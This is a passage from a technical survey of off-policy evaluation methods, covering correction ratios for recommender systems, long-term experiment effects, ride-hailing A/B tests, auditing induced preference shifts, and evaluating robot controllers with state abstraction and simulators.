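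This doesn't remove the difference, because with the entire history as the state, the state ratio within a session is again the product of the earlier action ratios. Matveev and colleagues drop those factors during training to reduce variance, so training still uses the logged mix of states. Their evaluation restores them by using a doubly robust estimator with whole-run weights. By that measure, the new policy earned more reward per session than two standard baselines, but the comparison comes from the log and a fitted model of user responses, not from a live test. It also takes the first state of each session from the log. If the new policy changes people's listening, they will start later sessions with different histories, and an estimate of reward per session won't include that effect.

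### Long-term effects from short experiments

Platforms usually test a change on a random sample of users for a few weeks. A short test of the news app would find click rates of 35% for sensational stories and 25% for informative ones. If the app showed only one kind of story permanently, the rates would be 27.5% for sensational stories and 32.5% for informative ones, so the test would favor the wrong policy. But the test would also record how each story changes a user's state, and flow balance can use those transitions to estimate the long-run click rates.

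Tran, Bibaut and Kallus (2023), in *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments*, develop this idea at Netflix. Their doubly robust estimator uses single transitions from a randomized experiment and an occupancy ratio fitted against a critic. The usual alternative is a surrogate index, which uses historical data to predict a long-term outcome from early measurements. Tran and colleagues show that the index captures only the effect of treatment up to the time of those measurements, so it misses any later changes in users caused by a new feature that stays on.

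One test of the method used a simulated streaming service, where the state was a subscriber's tenure and the outcome was revenue. With two periods of data, the estimates generally matched the true effect for treatments lasting 1 to 120 periods. A surrogate index measured in the second period gave the same estimate for every duration, which was too low for all but the shortest. Making mid-range tenures scarce in the data visibly affected the variance only when those records had a hundredth of their normal weight. Hiding a variable that drove tenure severely biased the estimates, making the treatment look less effective than it was. A second test used a sepsis simulator. The paper has no results from real subscribers.

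As in HeartSteps, data from randomized choices may not cover the states people reach after months of a new policy. In *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) simulated users with varying engagement, tenure and risk of leaving. As the treatment moved users toward states that were rare in the data, an estimator given the exact occupancy ratio became more variable, and its confidence intervals missed the true value too often. There was too little data on those states, a problem that a better-fitted ratio wouldn't have solved.

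Their remedy is to restrict the value function, for example by assuming that its difference between the new and old policies depends on a few features. They applied it to data from a health app that chose four times a day whether to send an activity message, a diet message or nothing. The log had 179,165 transitions from 287 people. The candidate policy sent more activity messages to people who had recently been inactive and hadn't already received many. Its estimated effect was 1.1% fewer steps over the following hour, with a 95% interval from 3.2% fewer to 0.9% more. Combining FQE with DualDICE gave an interval from about 7% fewer to 7% more. The narrower interval depends on the value function being linear in the chosen features. If it isn't, the interval describes the best linear approximation and may not contain the policy's real effect.

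### Ride-hailing as a single sequence of decisions

In a marketplace, even a randomized test can mislead, because a driver sent to one passenger is unavailable to another. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats a whole city as one unit that moves from state to state. A ride-hailing company wanted to test a rule that assigns orders to nearby drivers who are about to finish a trip, instead of only to drivers who are free. It alternated the two rules every half hour for two weeks in one city. The state consisted of the number of requests, the drivers' time online and a measure of how well supply matched demand, and the outcome was drivers' total income.

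Shi and colleagues estimated a value function for each rule and tested the difference at the end of each day from the seventh onward. On the twelfth day, they could conclude that the new rule raised income, by almost 2%. An ordinary t-test, which ignores effects on later half hours, gave a p-value of 0.18. When they compared the old rule with itself over a different two weeks, their test correctly found no difference.

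They rejected importance weighting because, at any moment, each rule had a probability of 0 or 1 of being in force. This objection applies to ratios of action probabilities, but not necessarily to a state-action ratio. Each rule was in force for about half of the log, so both could appear in similar market conditions. Methods such as FORE or DualDICE need only these pooled records.

Coverage is the more serious limitation, because the rules alternated so quickly that the log has no record of the city after several uninterrupted hours under the new one. Longer intervals would provide such records but add noise. In one example from Shi and colleagues, switching daily instead of half-hourly makes the variance about nine times as large. Their discount of 0.6 also corresponds to an average horizon of 75 minutes, so the result concerns the near future. Ride-sharing companies still face this problem,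 and *A Two-armed Bandit Framework for A/B Testing* (2025) proposes a way to increase the power of such tests to detect small effects.

### Will the recommender change what users want?

A policy can maximize engagement by finding what people like or by shifting their tastes toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. Both raise the click rate, so an auditor has to estimate users' tastes to tell which is happening. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this before deployment by fitting a simulator of users to logged interactions.

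The log doesn't record users' tastes, so estimating them requires a choice model, which is a known rule for how tastes lead to choices. In the model used here, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to the product of how common it is among the items shown and an exponential function of how much the user likes it. If 80% of the stories shown are about politics, a user with no preference will choose politics 80% of the time. A user who chooses politics 80% of the time when it makes up only half of the stories must have a fairly strong taste for it.

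1. Train a network to predict a user's next tastes from past recommendations and choices. Adjust it until the predicted tastes, passed through the choice model, reproduce the choices in the log.
2. Give the network a real user's history and let the candidate policy recommend the next items.
3. Draw a choice from the predicted tastes and add it to the history.
4. Repeat from step 2, over many simulated futures, and record how the tastes change.

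The result is a forecast of how much time users will spend holding different tastes. To judge whether a shift in tastes is a problem, Carroll and colleagues also score the chosen items by the tastes users started with and by the tastes they would have developed under a random recommender. They call shifts under the random recommender "natural", but acknowledge that random recommendations only approximate having no recommender.

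All the tests used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true tastes. The log had 10,000 histories of ten steps each, from a mixture of policies. The simulation rewarded manipulating users, since those with certain tastes chose more predictably. One policy maximized only long-run engagement, and a second was also penalized for scoring poorly on the other two measures.

| Items scored by | Engagement only: true | Engagement only: forecast | Penalized: true | Penalized: forecast |
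|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |

The forecasts rank the two policies correctly on every measure, and Carroll and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the approach could work. An audit also needs the sizes of the scores to be accurate, and the forecast was too favorable to the policy that manipulated users. Judged by users' initial tastes, or by the tastes they would have had under a random recommender, that policy left them slightly worse off than items of no value to them would have. Both actual scores were therefore negative, but the forecast scores were positive, so an audit with a limit of zero would have approved the policy.

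These tests used a correct choice model. In a separate check with an incorrect one, predictions of tastes remained close to the best possible, and errors in predicting choices were a good indication of how wrong the choice model was. This indication is useful because choices can be observed. Real tastes probably also depend on friends, events and beliefs that the log doesn't record.

An auditor who doesn't trust a choice model can use the correction ratio to estimate how much of the time users would choose almost entirely from one topic under the candidate policy. To do this, let $g$ be 1 when at least 90% of a user's last 50 choices come from one topic, and 0 otherwise. None of the recommender studies discussed here reports such an estimate. It would reveal a large change before launch if the log contains enough users with such narrow histories, but it would not show whether users' tastes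 had narrowed or only the selection offered to them.

### What large platforms do to the ratio

With millions of items, a few records can receive very large weights. If the old system showed a video once in 100,000 times and the candidate shows it once in ten, the action ratio is 10,000 before any correction for the state. Chen and colleagues cap this ratio at about 20, and raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%. A cap helps training, but in an audit it reduces the weight of the recommendations that distinguish the candidate from the old system. Grouping similar items seems safer when the groups predict both the response and the next state.

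Many recommenders always show the items with the highest scores, so the true probability of showing anything else is zero. YouTube's log combined several systems, some of them deterministic, and nobody had recorded their probabilities. Chen and colleagues fitted one model to the mixture, treating differences between systems as random. This is reasonable if the recorded state explains which system served which user. But the fitted model gives every item a positive probability, even items no system would have shown, so a gap in coverage looks like a very large weight. Errors in the fitted probabilities also multiply in whole-run weights, though not in state-action ratios. If each probability is 10% too low, the whole-run weight after 20 recommendations is 8.2 times too large.

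Platforms can add randomness to their recommendations on purpose. YouTube tried this on 5% of users, and a model trained partly on their data increased viewing time by 0.07%. To avoid inappropriate recommendations, YouTube drew only from items that already scored well, so the data still didn't cover the rest of the catalogue.

A video uploaded yesterday does not appear in last month's log, so its ratio is undefined unless the auditor describes it by features it shares with older videos. As the catalogue changes, users may also respond differently to the same recommendation, and the log's transitions go out of date. Comparisons between policies can be more robust to such changes than forecasts for one policy. For example, the method of Tran and colleagues allows outcomes to rise or fall over time as long as the change is the same for treated and untreated users.

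When users influence one another, a ratio fitted to individual histories describes what happens when only one user switches to the candidate policy. If everyone switches, different items become popular and people share different things with their friends, so the transitions change. Treating a whole city or community as the unit, as Shi and colleagues did, includes these effects but leaves far less data. Their two-week experiment involved a large fleet but yielded only 672 half-hour records from a single run.

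## Use in robotics

A robot's log records the state of the machine itself, often many times a second, whereas a recommender's log omits what its users want. An auditor of a robot arm might ask how much time a new controller will spend within half a metre of a person, with a joint near its mechanical limit, or off the paths that human operators demonstrated. The first two can be treated as ordinary shares of time if the log includes the relevant distances and angles. But correction ratios are hard to learn for robots, and almost all tests of these ratios have used simulated robots.

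Two controllers can do the same job with their limbs in different positions, so their recorded states hardly overlap. Most controllers also vary their actions very little. Suppose the logging controller and the candidate aim for the same motor commands, but the logging controller adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each command and the candidate only 0.1. The mean squared ratio is 3.57 for a single command and $3.57^7$, or about 7,400, for an arm that needs seven. A million records would then be worth about 135 direct observations, even if both controllers visited exactly the same states. For a candidate with no noise, the state-action ratio doesn't exist, because its exact command has probability zero in the log.

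Demonstrations add a further problem because operators mostly record successful runs. If the log contains only these, the correction ratio is undefined in states those runs never visited. If a new policy has even a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated states at each command, then at 50 commands a second only about 2% of its eight-second runs will stay within them to the end.

### Projecting the state onto fewer variables

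Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction*, address the lack of overlap between states. One of their examples is a simulated four-legged "ant" that has to walk through a U-shaped maze. Its state has 29 variables, mostly describing its body. Two policies will rarely put its legs in the same position, but any policy that gets through the maze has to follow roughly the same path. Pavse and Hanna therefore keep only the ant's two coordinates and merge all states that share them. If $z$ is a group of merged states, its ratio is

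$$\bar w(z,a)=\frac{\sum_{s\in z}d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_{s\in z}d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

The merged ratio is the average of the original states' ratios, each weighted by its share of the log. Averaging removes the variation within groups and leaves only the variation between them, so the variance of the ratio can't increase. It stays the same only if nothing merges or if the merged states already had equal ratios. In a small test problem, two equivalent states have ratios of about 0 and 100, and their merged ratio is 1, so about 99% of the log's records must come from the state with the low ratio. Merging the two reduces the variance from about 99 to zero, so 10,000 records are worth 10,000 direct observations instead of 100.

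The projection doesn't merge actions, however. If the seven-command controllers above choose the same commands throughout each group, the factor of 7,400 remains.

#### When the merged ratio is valid

The true merged ratio gives the correct average reward if merged states have the same reward for each action. Learning that ratio from the projected log requires two more conditions:

- For each action, merged states must have the same chance of leading to each other group.
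- The candidate must choose its actions in the same way in all the states of a group.

If these conditions don't hold, the log can misrepresent a group because it reflects the old policy's mix of states. If the old delivery robot usually stayed near the corridor's entrance, where turning round is easy, the whole corridor will look easy to leave in the log. A candidate policy that goes further in would get stuck more often than the ratio implies. Pavse and Hanna warn that these two conditions may be hard to verify. An auditor can at least run the candidate on the logged states in a group to compare its choices, and test whether the discarded variables help predict the next group.

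#### Experiments

Pavse and Hanna added the projection to BestDICE and tested it on four simulated robots.

| Task | Variables before | Variables after | What the projection keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for a target | 11 | 4 | Direction and distance to the target, joint speeds |
| Two-legged walker | 18 | 3 | Position and tilt of the body |
| Arm pushing an object | 23 | 6 | Object's position relative to the arm and the goal |
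| Ant in a maze | 29 | 2 | Location |

With the same number of logged runs, the projected version predicted reward more accurately than ordinary BestDICE. It was also less sensitive to the learning rate. In the accuracy comparison, each method used whichever of five learning rates gave it the lowest error.

These tests provide less evidence about visitation. All four projections met the condition on rewards but not the other two, so the fitted ratios may be wrong even where the reward predictions improved. Pavse and Hanna compared estimated with true visitation only in the small test problem. The estimates were accurate when all the conditions held, but generally failed when Pavse and Hanna altered the problem to break those conditions. Too much compression also made results unreliable for the reaching arm, where keeping only the distance to the target satisfied the condition on rewards.

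#### Hazards inside a merged state

None of the four projections keeps the joint angles, so none could show how long a joint spends near its limit. Merging safe and unsafe states can also make an estimate wrong. Suppose the delivery robot's projection records only whether the robot is in the corridor. A blind corner accounts for 10% of the short-route corridor records in the log, but would account for 30% of the candidate's time in the corridor. Because the merged ratio gives every short-route corridor record the same weight, it can correctly estimate that the candidate would spend 61.6% of its time in the corridor and still put its time at the corner at 6.2% instead of 18.5%.

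A projection can meet all three conditions and still leave out a hazard. If neither the controller's actions nor the reward depends on where people are, and people never block the robot's way, a projection that drops their positions is valid for predicting reward. The auditor therefore has to keep every variable that defines a hazard, along with any that help predict how those variables change. This makes the projected state larger, and adding a hazard later may require a new projection and a new fit.

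In *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States*, Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024) learn the projection from logged data instead of choosing it by hand. They compress the state repeatedly while preserving the Markov property, and their theory covers value-based and doubly robust estimators as well as those based on ratios. Their conditions preserve information about the reward, so an auditor would need to define the reward as the hazard.

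### Tests on physical robots

Katdare, Jiang and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Marginalized Importance Sampling for Off-Environment Policy Evaluation*, tested DICE methods on a real Kinova arm with seven joints. People moved the arm by remote control to produce the logged data, which covered the arm's workspace well. The new policy was a simple controller that moves the arm to a chosen position.

Three standard methods, DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE, had mean squared errors about three times that of an ordinary physics simulator. Katdare and colleagues then combined the simulator with the log by splitting the ratio in two:

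$$\frac{d^{\pi}}{d^{D}}=\frac{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}{d^{D}}\times\frac{d^{\pi}}{d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}}.$$

The factor $d^{\pi}_{\text{sim}}/d^{D}$ can be large, but it is easy to learn because the auditor can sample from both the simulator and the log. The auditor needs a critic only for the remaining factor, which is close to one if the simulator is good. The delivery robot's faulty simulator gives a corridor share of 54.9%. With this simulator, the critic would have to find values of 1.12 and 0.85 instead of 15.26 and 2.40.

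On the Kinova arm, this reduced the simulator's mean squared error by about 60%. In simulated tests, the advantage shrank as the simulator became less realistic. The arm experiment covered one simple task, averaged over ten positions. It measured reward, so it doesn't show whether the estimated visitation was right. *Off Environment Evaluation Using Convex Risk Minimization* (Katdare, Liu and Driggs Campbell, 2021), an earlier arm study, corrected each simulated transition separately and multiplied the corrections along a run. Its error bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

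Many newer controllers work directly from camera images. *RoboFQE* notes that DICE-type ratios have not been validated on such high-dimensional input, and uses FQE instead. A pretrained vision network turns the images into features, and a second model classifies the last image as success or failure. For three controllers stacking blocks with a real arm, FQE's estimated success rates had an average relative error of 7.5%. Three learned video simulators had errors of 10% to 25%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in long simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, where FQE's error was below 6% and all three video simulators' errors exceeded 50%.

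An auditor could replace the success detector with one that marks every image in which a person is too close. FQE would then estimate the discounted time the policy spends near people, but the paper tests only task success. FQE's accuracy also depends on data coverage, and how strongly it depends on coverage when the inputs are images is an open question.

### Rolling the controller out in a simulator

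Robotics laboratories now put much of their effort into simulated trials. Engineers specify the objects, contact forces and the robot's mechanics in a physics simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports a correlation of 0.92 between success in one such simulator, SIMPLER, and success on real robots. Scoring controllers by how closely they reproduced recorded actions gave a correlation of 0.31.

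A video model learns the environment from recordings. It receives the current camera images and the controller's planned movements, then generates the next images, which the controller uses to choose its next movements. Google DeepMind built such a simulator on its Veo video generator. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller for a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately on familiar tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low.

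The researchers also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds, then recreated those scenes with real objects. For the strongest version of the controller, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change.

They used similar edits to look for unsafe behavior. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The robot did the same in real trials with props. So the simulator can find real hazards, but the paper doesn't report how many predicted hazards failed to occur in reality or how many real ones the simulator missed. An auditor therefore can't treat videos that show no hazards as evidence that a controller is safe.

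#### Errors in predicted success

Other video simulators have tended to err in the opposite direction from Veo, overestimating how often a policy succeeds. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that baseline models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. It reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulation rather than a real robot.

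Training on failures appears to help. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and real success across 12 combinations of controller and task. However, the fitted line still gives a predicted success rate of about 11% for a controller that never succeeds, down from 18% without the failure data.

Some of the highest correlations come from an easier test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six controllers, but the video model received each controller's action sequence in advance. An error in the generated images therefore couldn't change what the controller did next, whereas in a real audit it could.

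A low average error in predicted success rates can also hide poor detection of rare events. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed actions from 105 real trials and predicted seven controllers' success rates with an average error of 4.8 points. Its figures imply that only nine trials succeeded, and the model correctly identified three of them. Always predicting failure would have given an average error of 8.6 points. A low average error would likewise be weak evidence that a model can detect a rare hazard.

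Hazards also depend on when and how a controller fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared six video models on the type and stage of real failures in two tasks, and found that the best model depended on both the task and the measure. A simulator that worked well on one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

#### Comparing the routes

| Route | What it assumes | What can happen outside its data |
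|---|---|---|
| Correction ratio | The log covers the candidate's states and actions, and the state is complete | The ratio may not exist, and a fitted one can assign the missing time elsewhere |
| FQE on recorded runs | The same coverage, and correct labels for the outcome | The network extrapolates from situations it treats as similar |
| Physics simulator | Correct objects, contact forces and human behavior | The simulated physics still applies but may be wrong, especially for soft objects or liquids |
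| Video model | Training videos with similar interactions and failures | The video can look plausible while objects appear from nowhere or failed grasps succeed |

Evaluators can measure how long the robot stays near a person in simulated runs, including in situations missing from the log. But the comparisons above mostly concern task success, so they don't show that simulated time near people is accurate. Veo's runs also last only eight seconds, which is too short to show how a controller behaves over a working day.

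A few real trials can correct a simulator's estimate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines them with many simulated trials to give a valid confidence interval for any bounded measure, such as a share of time. Suppose a robot spends 6% of its time near people in thousands of simulated runs. In 40 real runs matched to simulated ones, the real share is 1.5 percentage points higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The corrected estimate is 7.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 9%. If the real share has a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, the 40 real runs alone would give an interval more than twice as wide.

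The number of real trials still limits how precisely the rate of a rare event can be estimated. If the robot touches nobody in 40 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs with contact is about 7%.
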